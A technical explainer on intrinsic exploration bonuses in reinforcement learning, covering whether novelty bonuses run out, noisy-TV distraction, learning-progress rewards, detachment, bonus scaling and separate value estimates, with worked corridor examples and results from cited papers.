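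The number of states also affects how far the bonus shrinks during training. An agent that spreads a million steps evenly over 20 rooms visits each one 50,000 times, and its last bonuses are about 0.004. If it spreads them over 10,000 states, the last bonuses are 0.1. Over a million states they are 1, so a bonus that vanishes in theory can still be at full size when training ends.

If the agent receives a bonus of 1 only on its first visit to each state, the total before weighting cannot exceed the number of states, which is 20 in the corridor of 20 rooms. However, a learner that updates its estimates gradually may not learn the way back to a room from a single bonus. One visit also gives the agent only one sample of a random outcome.

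Information gain is also limited, because on average an agent can't learn more than it was uncertain about at the start. In the example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, the agent begins with 2 bits of uncertainty about whether and when an alarm will ring. Every policy eventually gains those 2 bits on average, even if it skips the informative inspection. The total count bonus is infinite and its long-run average is zero, again for every policy, so none of these figures can be used to rank policies. Over any limited period, though, inspecting yields more information gain than skipping the inspection, while skipping it yields a larger count bonus if the period is at least 64 steps. A designer therefore has to check both whether a bonus runs out and which behaviour it rewards in the meantime.

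*A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2019) defines information value so that it runs out. One axiom gives an observation value only if it changes the agent's memory. Another requires the memory to settle as the agent learns, so that the value falls to zero. This second axiom assumes what a designer needs to check, since a predictor that faces random data, or that forgets, may never settle.

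### Randomness that keeps paying

A bonus based on prediction error never runs out where the environment is random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from a bonus called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose a television jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels when the agent presses a button. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/32, so every press yields a bonus of 5 bits, however often the agent has pressed before. A door that always leads to the same room yields no bonus once the model has learned where it leads. Under a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent does best by seeking out the most random events it can find. The paper's experiments use squared error, which has the same flaw.

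They had not noticed this effect in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in the first of nine rooms in a 3D maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the ninth. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. PPO trained on the task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

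Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, whether the system predicted fixed random features of the next observation or features learned with an inverse model. In long runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

The inverse-model features would probably omit a television that changed channels by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the extra action as a "remote control". This action makes the picture depend on what the agent does, so the features retain the picture.

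The distraction also harms the model that produces the bonus. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this on a 30 × 30 grid in which the model had to predict 200 values for each cell. In one half of the grid, the values were predictable. In the other half, every visit produced 200 new coin flips, which cause an error of about 7.07 that training cannot remove. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error had a model with an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, about the same as for pure noise. When the agent was rewarded for improvement in prediction instead, the error on the same cells was 2.94. Both agents' errors are averages over five runs.

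RND doesn't predict the next observation, but its bonus can still fail to run out. It would learn 32 fixed pictures and stop giving a bonus for them, but if the screen shows a new picture every time, the predictor keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs and the bonus continues. Exact visit counts have the same weakness.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. RND gave its highest bonuses for watching the noisy screen. Plain PPO, which has no bonus to draw the agent to the screen, scored 0.85. Only RND with an added memory module scored higher, at 0.9. In a noisy enough environment, a badly chosen bonus can therefore make an agent perform worse than it would with no bonus.

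### Separating ignorance from noise

Prediction error combines epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data the agent collects. A bonus must therefore reward only epistemic uncertainty if it is to run out.

One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* trains a model to predict both the next observation and the variance of the prediction error, and sets the bonus to the actual squared error minus the predicted variance. At the door that leads left or right with equal probability, a trained model's squared error stays at 0.25, but the model also predicts a variance of 0.25, so the bonus is zero. The door still produces a bonus until the model has learned the variance.

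Another remedy is to calculate how much the agent expects to learn from an action. Given several models that fit the data so far, this expected information gain is

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If two equally plausible models both give the left side a probability of 0.5, each term is 1 bit and the gain is zero. If one model gives the left side 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. The outcome is equally uncertain in both cases, but opening the door would help the agent decide between the models only in the second.

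*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a bonus equal to information gain vanishes under certain conditions. The next state must be an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise of constant size. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. If this distribution concentrates on the true function as data accumulate, further observations hardly change it, so the information gain converges to zero. The value of a policy with the bonus then converges to its value on the task reward alone.

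The theorem depends on the agent's beliefs concentrating on the true function. For this to happen, its initial beliefs must not rule out that function, and its data must be sufficient to distinguish it from the alternatives. An agent that stays in one room may never collect such data. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the bonus disappears once the agent has learned its environment, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it.

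The same work gives a rate for one class of models, Gaussian processes with a suitable prior. With n observations, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. With d = 2 and α = 2, the exponent is −1/3, and halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data. With d = 10 and the same smoothness, it takes 128 times as much. A count bonus needs only 4 times as many visits to halve, but it treats every state separately and learns nothing about one state from another. The rate assumes that the agent collects data passively or at random, and choosing the data well may improve on it.

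Practical systems usually approximate the Bayesian updates with an ensemble of models and measure expected information gain by how much the models disagree. The theorem doesn't cover the errors of that approximation. The work illustrates the approximation on a simple prediction problem in which one region is much noisier than the rest. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions was high in the noisy region, but the expected information gain stayed low because the models had plenty of data there.

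Small fluctuations can remain even in a good model. Peterson and Verstynen handle these with a "boredom threshold", ε. Their agent follows its exploration policy only while the information value minus ε is greater than the task reward, and otherwise follows a policy that maximises the task reward. The threshold filters out small fluctuations, but a noisy television whose information value stays above ε would still keep the agent watching. Their proof that exploration reaches every state also assumes that actions have fixed results.

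### Paying for learning progress

Learning progress is the improvement in a model's predictions, the quantity Schmidhuber proposed to reward in 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version for neural networks called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation and records the logarithm of its mean squared error. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large that error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is the difference:

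intrinsic reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

If an update cuts the error in a new room from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus there is ln 2, or 0.69. At the television, the error is the same before and after the update, so the bonus is zero on average. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error from 0.04 to 0.02 also gives a bonus of 0.69. The bonus can therefore last as long as the error keeps halving, even when the remaining error is too small to matter for the task.

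The error model averages over past errors, which prevents the bonus from becoming negative when the network has improved. That could happen if the system instead saved the old network and compared the two errors directly, because a single random observation can fit the old network better than the improved one. Hou and colleagues prove that their bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least proportional to it, under assumptions that include independent, normally distributed noise.

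The first test used images of handwritten digits to measure how quickly the bonus runs out. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps, and until then its bonus differed between the two. A bonus based on the distance between new and remembered states stayed higher for the random digits.

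In another test, the agent drove a car in a valley, and Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and returned a random observation. These are the average shares of bins that the agent visited in five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
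| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Without noise, the ensemble explored considerably more. The collapse of the inverse-model features fits the television maze result. The poor result for subtracting noise is harder to interpret, because that method also did badly without noise.

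In a larger environment, a good bonus can rise again after it has decayed, so a rise in the average bonus is not in itself a fault. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues found that the bonus decayed gradually as the agent exhausted the rooms it could reach, then rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had never seen.

### Bonuses that refill

Episodic bonuses reset at the start of every episode. Suppose the agent in the 20-room corridor receives a bonus of 1, weighted by β = 0.1, the first time it enters each room in an episode. A full pass then gives a total weighted bonus of 2, twice the task reward, even after 10,000 passes. The lifelong count bonus, which keeps its record throughout training, would add 0.02 per pass by then.

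Resetting the record makes sense when the environment changes between episodes. In a game that generates a new maze each time, a lifelong record may mark a type of corner as familiar even though the agent has never visited that part of the current maze. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* credits episodic bonuses with much of the progress in such environments. These bonuses still run out within an episode, because the agent receives little or no bonus for returning to the same place.

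*Never Give Up* (2020) combines the two kinds of novelty. Its bonus quickly discourages the agent from revisiting a state within an episode and slowly discourages visits to states that it has seen in many episodes. It also uses features meant to ignore whatever the agent's actions don't influence. The episodic bonus is multiplied by a factor that depends on lifelong novelty:

intrinsic reward = episodic novelty × lifelong factor, where the factor lies between 1 and a fixed upper limit

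If the episodic novelty of a room is 0.3 and the lifelong factor is 3, the bonus is 0.9. As the room becomes familiar over many episodes, the factor falls to 1 and the bonus to 0.3, but neither falls further. The lifelong factor directs the agent towards rooms that are new to it, while the episodic part keeps rewarding visits to familiar rooms indefinitely. The method therefore fails the exhaustibility test by design, and the designer needs some other way to stop the bonus from competing with the task.

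A small change to the formula removes the permanent part of the bonus. NovelD, one of the two bonuses studied in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, rewards an increase in lifelong RND novelty from one state to the next, but only on the first visit to the new state in an episode. The episodic record can only cancel this bonus, so if RND novelty falls to zero everywhere, the bonus does too.

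Lifelong bonuses can also rise again by accident. A neural network that trains only on recent data often loses what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If an agent spends a long time in the east wing of a building, RND's predictor may become worse at copying its target for the west wing. The agent then receives a bonus for rooms it has visited thousands of times. A learning-progress bonus can return when the agent goes back to the west wing, because the model relearns what it has forgotten and the improvement counts as progress. Designers can reduce both problems by keeping older observations in the training data, or avoid them by storing the record of novelty outside a neural network.

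### A record that never resets between episodes

Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) use a record of this kind in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*. Their system, JAMEL, is a language-model agent that explores web applications by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. Its novelty signal is based on code coverage, a software-testing measure of which parts of a program have run at least once. After each action, the system counts the lines, branches, statements and functions of the application's code that have run so far. The agent earns 1 if this total has risen and 0 otherwise.

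Each exploration session has several episodes, all starting from the application's first page. The coverage record carries over between episodes, so an agent that repeats its earlier clicks gets no bonus. The total bonus is limited because each reward requires running at least one piece of code that had never run before. Random content is less distracting than it would be with a pixel-based bonus, since a news feed can show different headlines on every visit while running the same code. For the same reason, the bonus doesn't reward finding new information on a familiar type of page. It also works only with software that can report its coverage.

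Tian and colleagues evaluated JAMEL on 10 applications that it had not seen in training, with 50 steps in each. The scores are the average number of steps that increased coverage:

| System | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with screenshots | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.9 |
| JAMEL | JAMEL-9B | 20.7 |
| ReAct with text only | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.9 |
| MAI-UI | MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 |
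| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 5.9 |

In ReAct, a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and here it had the full session history. JAMEL compresses each earlier step into a single vector and used about 2,100 input tokens per step, compared with 46,500 for ReAct with screenshots.

JAMEL has no task reward, so these scores measure exploration alone. It learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues had a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications, discarded every episode that never increased coverage, and cut the others off after the last step that increased it. They then trained JAMEL on the 24,000 steps that remained. The work is good evidence that a novelty signal can require little computation and be impossible to collect twice for the same discovery. How an agent would balance the signal against a task reward remains untested.

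The curves for individual applications also show why a bonus of zero can be hard to interpret: the agent may have found nearly everything, or it may be stuck. On the video site Youku, every system stopped receiving rewards early, probably because there was little left to find. On the shopping site Pinduoduo, JAMEL went through long periods without reward because pop-up windows blocked the page and it kept trying to click on what was behind them.

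### Bonuses that run out too early

A bonus can also run out too early. *First return, then explore* (2020) uses the term "detachment" for an agent losing track of the frontier of what it knows, meaning the places from which it could usefully explore further.

Suppose that an entrance hall leads to two corridors like the one with 20 rooms. The agent explores the west corridor as far as room 10, using up most of the bonus on the way. It then happens to enter the east corridor, where every room is new, and trains there until that bonus runs out too. Meanwhile, its policy network forgets which doors to choose in the west. Room 11 in the west still has a full bonus, but the ten rooms before it have almost none, so the agent no longer has a trail of bonuses to follow. If it picks doors at random, it has a 1 in 2,048 chance of reaching room 11 in any attempt.

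This explanation depends on the agent forgetting. An agent with a perfect memory and a good planner would go back for the bonus in room 11. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to a distant intrinsic reward combined with catastrophic forgetting. The shape of the bonus also matters. A bonus for first visits leaves no trail through visited rooms, while 1/√n is still 0.1 in a room that the agent has visited 100 times. Episodic bonuses restore the whole trail in every episode, which is an argument for the design of *Never Give Up* even though its bonus never runs out.

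*Go-Explore* (2019) solves the problem by removing the need for a trail. The algorithm keeps an archive of the interestingly different states it has visited, along with a way to reach each one. It repeatedly selects a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new states to the archive. In the two-corridor example, west room 10 would stay in the archive while the agent explored the east, and the algorithm could select it at any point.

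Returning without exploring also prevents a related failure called derailment, in which random exploratory actions keep the agent from reaching the frontier. If each action has a 5% chance of being a fatal mistake, an agent completes a route of 100 actions only 0.6% of the time. The drawback of the archive is that the system needs a reliable way to return, such as restoring a saved state in a simulator or training a policy to reach chosen goals.

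*First return, then explore* presents detachment as a hypothesis about why many earlier algorithms failed, and the two-corridor case only illustrates it. The evidence for exploring after the return is more direct. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested the same algorithm with and without this step in grid mazes and simulated robot tasks. Agents that explored after returning reached more varied states and performed better. The comparison isolates the benefit of exploring from a chosen goal, but it doesn't measure how often agents with ordinary bonuses become detached.

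### A test with a frozen policy

A designer can check for all three failures by measuring the bonus on the same states throughout training. The average bonus the agent collects is not enough, because it also changes when the agent moves to a different part of the environment. A rise could mean that the agent has found a new region, as in Montezuma's Revenge, or that the bonus in an old region has gone back up.

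The test begins with a copy of the policy saved during training, once the agent knows part of the environment well. The designer freezes this copy, runs it through the familiar part, and saves the transitions. These should include transitions from any places with random outcomes. Some states that the agent has not reached are also useful, if the designer can get them from a simulator or from a person playing the game.

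There are then two measurements to make:

1. The designer keeps the policy frozen and lets only the bonus model continue to learn from what the policy encounters. The bonus should approach zero. Any part that levels off above zero comes from noise, from a model that can't learn the environment, or from a bonus that resets.
2. The designer returns to normal training and, at regular intervals, calculates the current bonus for the saved transitions without training the bonus model on them. Familiar states should stay near zero even when the agent has been elsewhere for a long time.

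The designer should plot the raw bonus separately for familiar, random and unvisited states. Many systems rescale the bonus during training, which can hide a real decline. Burda and colleagues, for example, divided it by a running estimate of the spread of returns. For a count bonus, the expected curve is known exactly, and 100 times as many visits should reduce the bonus to a tenth. For an episodic bonus, the designer should compare first visits to the same state in different episodes, since a decline within one episode doesn't show whether the bonus will be lower in the next.

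| What the plot shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus falls in predictable places but levels off in random ones | The bonus pays for noise | Ensemble disagreement or learning progress |
| The bonus for familiar states jumps back at the start of each episode | The record of novelty resets | A lifelong factor that can fall to zero |
| The bonus for familiar states creeps up while the agent is elsewhere | The predictor forgets | Older observations in the training data, or a permanent record |
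| The bonus for unvisited states falls before the agent reaches them | The bonus model generalises too far | More detailed features or a different predictor |
| Unvisited states still pay, but the agent no longer reaches the frontier | Detachment | An archive of states to return to |

The case in the last row requires one more measurement, because the bonus itself looks normal. At each interval, the designer can run the current policy and record how often it reaches the furthest places that earlier versions reached. In the two-corridor example, the bonus for west room 11 would stay at its full value while the share of attempts that reached west room 10 fell towards 1 in 1,024.

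## Adding the bonus to the environment reward

Several steps lie between a raw novelty score and the number on which the agent trains. RND is a useful example because Burda and colleagues published their settings in detail. Their program does the following:

1. It rescales the observations before passing them to the two RND networks.
2. It calculates the raw RND bonus.
3. It divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary.
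4. It clips the task reward so that it lies between −1 and 1.
5. It gives the task reward a coefficient of 2 and the bonus a coefficient of 1, the same balance as β = 0.5.
6. It estimates the return from each stream separately and adds the results.

### Rescaling the observations

For each pixel, the program subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation, and clips the result to the range −5 to 5. A random agent plays for a short time before training to provide sensible starting values for the mean and standard deviation. Only the two RND networks receive the rescaled pixels.

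RND needs this step because its fixed target network cannot adapt to very small or very similar inputs, as a network in training can. Given such inputs, the target network may produce almost the same output for every screen, so the predictor has little to learn about a new one.

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tested implementation details for eight bonuses, with PPO's settings held fixed. In Super Mario Bros without a task reward, RND scored zero when the only normalization was dividing the pixels by 255. Normalizing observations with a running mean and standard deviation helped RND and other bonuses that pass observations through random networks.

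### Scaling the bonus

The raw size of a novelty score is arbitrary. Doubling every output of both RND networks quadruples the squared distance between them, although the agent is no less familiar with its environment. *Beyond Surprise* gives the example of one method that gives a bonus of 200 on every step and another that gives 1 on novel steps and 0 on the rest. Only the second method distinguishes novel steps from the others, even though its bonuses are much smaller.

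Dividing by a running standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) gives an explicit recipe, which it applies to the task reward. For each copy of the environment, the program keeps a discounted sum x and updates it at every step:

x ← γx + latest reward

It then divides each reward by the standard deviation of x. If the designer multiplies every raw bonus by 1,000, x and its standard deviation also grow by a factor of 1,000, so the scaled bonus stays the same. The recipe measures the spread of returns because the agent's value function has to predict returns. A bonus that stays high for a hundred steps in a row changes the return much more than one that rises and falls from step to step.

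Experiments strongly support some form of scaling. Yuan and colleagues found that agents failed to explore with almost all of the eight bonuses when the bonus was left unscaled. In Super Mario Bros., they found that rescaling the bonus to run from 0 to 1 was more reliable than scaling by the standard deviation. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) reports a search that included fixed multipliers from 0.001 to 1, in which a procedure based on the running standard deviation worked best for every algorithm with an intrinsic reward.

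Some systems also subtract the mean. *DEIR* (2023) subtracts a moving average of the bonus before dividing. *Adventurer* (2025) subtracts the average bonus, adds the average task reward, and then divides by the spread of the bonus. Unlike division alone, subtraction can turn a small positive bonus into a penalty. This matters if the return stops at the end of an episode, because an agent that receives negative rewards tries to end the episode as quickly as possible, as Burda and colleagues point out in their study of curiosity.

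### How scaling can undo the decay

Dividing the bonus by its recent spread can defeat exhaustibility. Suppose the raw bonus is 0.5 and its spread is 0.25, so the scaled bonus is 2. Once the agent has learned the environment, both numbers are ten times smaller, but the scaled bonus is 0.05/0.025, which is still 2. The agent now receives as much for familiar places as it once did for new ones, and the bonus still weighs as heavily against the task reward.

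This follows partly from what Burda and colleagues wanted the scaling to do. They note that prediction errors vary in size between environments and over time, which makes it hard to find settings that always work. Keeping the scale constant over time conflicts with exhaustibility, though keeping it constant across environments does not.

The shorter the averaging window, the faster the decay disappears. *DEIR* updates its averages after each batch of experience and gives the old values a weight of 0.9, so the averages mostly reflect the last ten or so batches. DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, uses the shortest possible window, according to its documentation. It rescales the bonuses in each small training batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. At least one observation in every batch therefore earns the full bonus, even if the predictor has learned all of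 them almost perfectly.

A longer window delays the problem, but even averaging over all of training does not remove it. The next table assumes that the raw bonus and its spread both equal 1/√n at step n. For simplicity, it omits the extra spread from the falling average.

| Step n | Raw bonus | Divided by the current spread | Divided by the spread over all steps so far | Divided by the spread at step 1 |
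|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.001 |

Over a million steps, the raw bonus falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bonus divided by the spread over the whole history falls by a factor of only about 4. The spread shrinks too, because the early steps, where it was large, make up an ever smaller share of the history. The scaled bonus in that column is about 1/√(ln n + 0.58), which falls very slowly over a training run.

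Fixing the scale after a warm-up period preserves the decay. But if the agent later enters a region where the raw errors are much larger, the bonus could overwhelm the task reward. The designer can instead keep the running scale and reduce β during training.

Scaling by division does not change the relative size of bonuses at any one time. If the bonus in one room is ten times the bonus in another, it still is after scaling, so the bonus can continue to guide exploration. Late in training, however, the remaining differences may be mostly errors in the predictor, and the scaling magnifies them.

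*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) bases its bonus on errors in predicting future observations. It divides the bonus by a moving standard deviation, subtracts the moving average, and replaces negative results with zero. The agent therefore earns a bonus only where its prediction error is above average, which helps it concentrate on the least familiar places. The average falls as the model improves, so some errors usually remain above it. On ten Atari games that are hard to explore, a version without the last step performed about as well.

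### Making the task reward comparable

Clipping the task reward to between −1 and 1 lets a designer use the same coefficients in games with different scoring systems, but the agent can no longer tell a reward of 10 from a reward of 1,000. Guo and colleagues normalise the task reward instead, and add 0.1 times the bonus to it on Atari.

Comparing the two rewards at a single step can be misleading, because the bonus arrives at every step and a sparse task reward may arrive only once. If the scaled bonus averages 0.5 and γ is 0.99, its discounted sum is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, much larger than a single task reward of 1. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* therefore multiplies a task reward of 1 by three times the estimated sum, or 150 here. The factor of 3 allows for discounting when the task reward is still some steps away.

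For a set of small grid worlds, the DI-engine documentation uses a cruder correction that multiplies the last positive task reward of each episode by 1,000. It suggests the maximum episode length as a more general multiplier. It also reports that the balance between the task reward and the bonus was critical to performance in these grid worlds.

### Separate value estimates

The simplest design adds the bonus to the environment reward at each step and trains a single value function on the sum. Both rewards must then use the same discount factor and the same rule for what happens when an episode ends.

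RND avoids this by using the fact that a return is a sum. The total return equals the extrinsic return plus the intrinsic return, so a system can estimate them separately and add the estimates afterwards. Burda and colleagues gave the agent's network two outputs, called value heads, with V_E predicting the extrinsic return and V_I the intrinsic return. For each stream, their program calculates an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the value head predicted. It then trains the policy on the combination:

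A = 2 × A_E + 1 × A_I

The discount factor is 0.999 for the extrinsic stream and 0.99 for the intrinsic stream, so a task reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while a bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1%. The agent can therefore plan for a distant task reward without also pursuing every distant novelty.

In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Also raising the intrinsic discount factor to 0.999 made the score worse, although agents trained without a task reward had explored more rooms with that higher value. These comparisons are uncertain. When Burda and colleagues reran the best setting with ten new random seeds, performance differed greatly from the original five runs, perhaps because early choices, such as turning left or right in the first room, affect the whole run.

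Separate value estimates might also help when the two rewards share a discount factor, since the task reward follows a fixed rule and the bonus keeps changing, but the evidence is mixed. Burda and colleagues expected two value heads to do better even when both returns stopped at the end of the episode, but a single head did slightly better. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in a maze game. When the maze stayed the same during training, agents with two heads did much better than agents trained on the summed reward, and PPO without a bonus never found the goal. With 200 mazes, two heads again did better than the sum, but plain PPO reached the goal half the time and the bonuses did not significantly improve on it.

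In theory, separating the estimates need not change what the agent finally learns. *Agent57* (2020) proves that separate extrinsic and intrinsic action values, added with weight β, converge to the action values of the summed reward. The proof assumes that both estimates use the policy that is best for the mixture and that both streams have the same discount factor. In that case, any benefit of separation must come from easier learning during training.

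Agent57, a system for playing Atari games, uses two separate networks instead of two heads. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) explains that this stops the training updates for one reward stream from interfering with those for the other, which can help when novelty and the task reward favor different behavior. *When should agents explore?* (2021) adds a second head for the RND bonus to an agent that learns action values, which takes less compute than a second network. The second head has its own scaling but uses the same discount factor as the task reward, 0.997.

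### Letting the bonus continue after the game ends

In RND, the extrinsic return stops when the game ends, but the intrinsic return continues into the next game. Losing the last life therefore affects the intrinsic value estimate only by sending the agent back to the start.

Burda and colleagues illustrate the reason with a player who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. Suppose the attempt succeeds 20% of the time, success leads to future bonuses worth 10, and failure ends the game. A safe route leads to bonuses worth 3. If the return stops when the game ends, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the agent takes the safe route. If the return continues into the next game, failure only means having to play through the familiar opening again. If the start of that game is worth 2.5, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, and the agent tries it.

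The same rule would be harmful for the task reward, because an agent could find a reward near the start of the game, collect it, lose deliberately, and repeat this forever. With an episodic return, losing removes all the task reward the agent could still have earned in that game.

The end of an episode can also reveal information about the task. In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to score well in some games, such as Breakout, because agents that stay alive longer tend to score more. A bonus that is always positive has a similar effect if the return stops at death. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal to measure exploration alone.

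In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on the RND bonus found more rooms when the intrinsic return continued across games than when it ended with each game. With a task reward added, agents with the continuing return still found more rooms, but the difference was smaller and the average score was about the same.

### Three objections to a plain sum

Morere and Ramos set out three objections to training one value function on the summed reward in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*.

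The first objection is that the bonus falls during training, so the agent has to keep relearning values it had already estimated. It therefore needs more data, even if the task reward never changes.

They also object that old bonuses stay in the value estimates after the agent has used them up. Suppose bonuses have raised an action's estimated value by 1, the bonus is now zero, and each update moves the estimate 10% of the way towards its target. After ten more tries, 0.35 of the old bonus remains in the estimate, and it takes 22 tries for the remainder to fall below 0.1. An agent can spend this time moving back and forth between neighbouring states that are no longer novel.

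Finally, with a plain sum, the designer cannot quickly change the balance between the bonus and the task reward. Changing β affects only future rewards, and the existing estimates still reflect the old weight, so the designer cannot simply switch off exploration to see how well the agent would do at the task.

Their alternative postpones the sum until the agent chooses an action. One function, Q, learns from the task reward, and another, U, learns from the bonus. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

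Q(s,a) + κU(s,a)

where κ has the role of β. Setting κ to zero immediately gives a policy based on Q alone, and a large κ gives one that mainly explores. U still has a moving target and can still hold old bonuses, but neither problem spreads to Q. The estimates in Q do change as the policy changes, though the reward they learn from stays the same.

Morere and Ramos compared the two designs using the same learning algorithm and bonus, which was 0 for a new pair of state and action and −1 for a repeated one. In Cliff Walking, a small grid with a cliff to avoid, they stopped exploration after 30 episodes. The agents with separate functions kept performing well, while the returns of those trained on the sum dropped sharply. The summed version also did worse when the task rewards and exploration weights were 100 times larger, even though the balance between the two was the same.

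In a taxi game, exploration stopped once an agent had passed a test in five consecutive episodes. Both designs usually reached this target, after an average of 111 episodes with separate functions and 242 with the sum. The average return afterwards was 0.08 with separate functions and −33.26 with the sum, with wide variation between runs.

These experiments show the advantage in control, but they exaggerate the disadvantage of a plain sum in ordinary training. In Cliff Walking, Morere and Ramos stopped all learning when they stopped exploration, so the agents trained on the sum could not correct their estimates. Both designs improved at a similar rate when exploration resumed. The tasks are also small enough for a table of values, so the results are weak evidence about large neural networks.

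### Giving the agent its own counts

Another remedy is to make the reward stationary by adding the counts to the agent's observation. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that a count bonus looks unpredictable only because the agent cannot see the counts. They compare it to a reward that follows one rule on even steps and another on odd steps. An agent that does not know whether the current step is odd or even cannot learn the best policy, but adding that fact to its observation makes the reward predictable.

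SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration) adds the visit counts to the agent's observation, so the bonus is a fixed function of what the agent observes. The counts change by a simple rule, since each step adds one to the count of the state just visited.

In the entrance hall with two corridors, an agent without the counts has to learn to go west while the west is new, then unlearn this and go east. With the counts, it can learn to take the corridor with the lower counts, and that rule remains correct throughout training.

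The drawback is a much larger set of possible observations. If each of 20 rooms can have a count from 0 to 9, there are 10^20 combinations of counts for every position. SOFE therefore relies on the network to generalise between similar counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected this to be easier for networks than tracking a changing reward.

SOFE was tested in a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated actions. Both PPO and a version of PPO with memory came close to the best possible score only with SOFE. The version with memory might have been able to keep its own counts, so the result suggests that learning is easier when the counts are supplied directly.

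The method also works for bonuses that don't use exact counts. For an elliptical bonus, the record of experience is the matrix Λ, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the agent either the whole matrix or its diagonal. In a maze game with new layouts and graphics in each episode, an agent with an elliptical bonus reached the goal consistently only when it was given this record.

The SOFE paper also compares SOFE with *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), or DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. The comparison uses DeepSea, a sparse-reward task that gets harder with size. In versions based on DQN, DeRL scored higher at size 14 (0.95 to 0.78), but SOFE scored higher at size 20 (0.70 to 0.40) and size 30 (0.42 to 0.10). With PPO at size 24, DeRL scored 0.63 and SOFE 0.07. SOFE's advantage at larger sizes therefore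 depends on the learning algorithm, though SOFE is much simpler because it trains only one policy.

SOFE deals with the moving target, and it can reduce the problem of old bonuses because a room with a count of 100 is a different input from the same room with a count of 0. It does not give the designer quick control, since β is still part of the reward. The designer also has to keep supplying counts after training because the policy takes them as input. If the system divides the bonus by a running spread, the agent needs that spread as input too, or the reward will again depend partly on something the agent can't observe.

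### The corridor, step by step

Suppose the agent in the 20-room corridor observes the room number, and the running mean and standard deviation of these numbers are 6 and 4. Room 20 then becomes (20 − 6)/4 = 3.5, which is within the limit of 5.

Suppose the RND error is 0.004 in every room and the running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns is 0.02. The scaled bonus is then 0.004/0.02 = 0.2 per room. Clipping leaves the task reward of 1 unchanged, and its coefficient of 2 raises it to 2.

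The agent is at the entrance and will make no mistakes after its first choice. If it takes the correct door, it enters room 20 after 19 further steps, so its extrinsic return is 2 × 0.999^19 = 1.96. If it takes the wrong door, the episode ends and its extrinsic return is 0.

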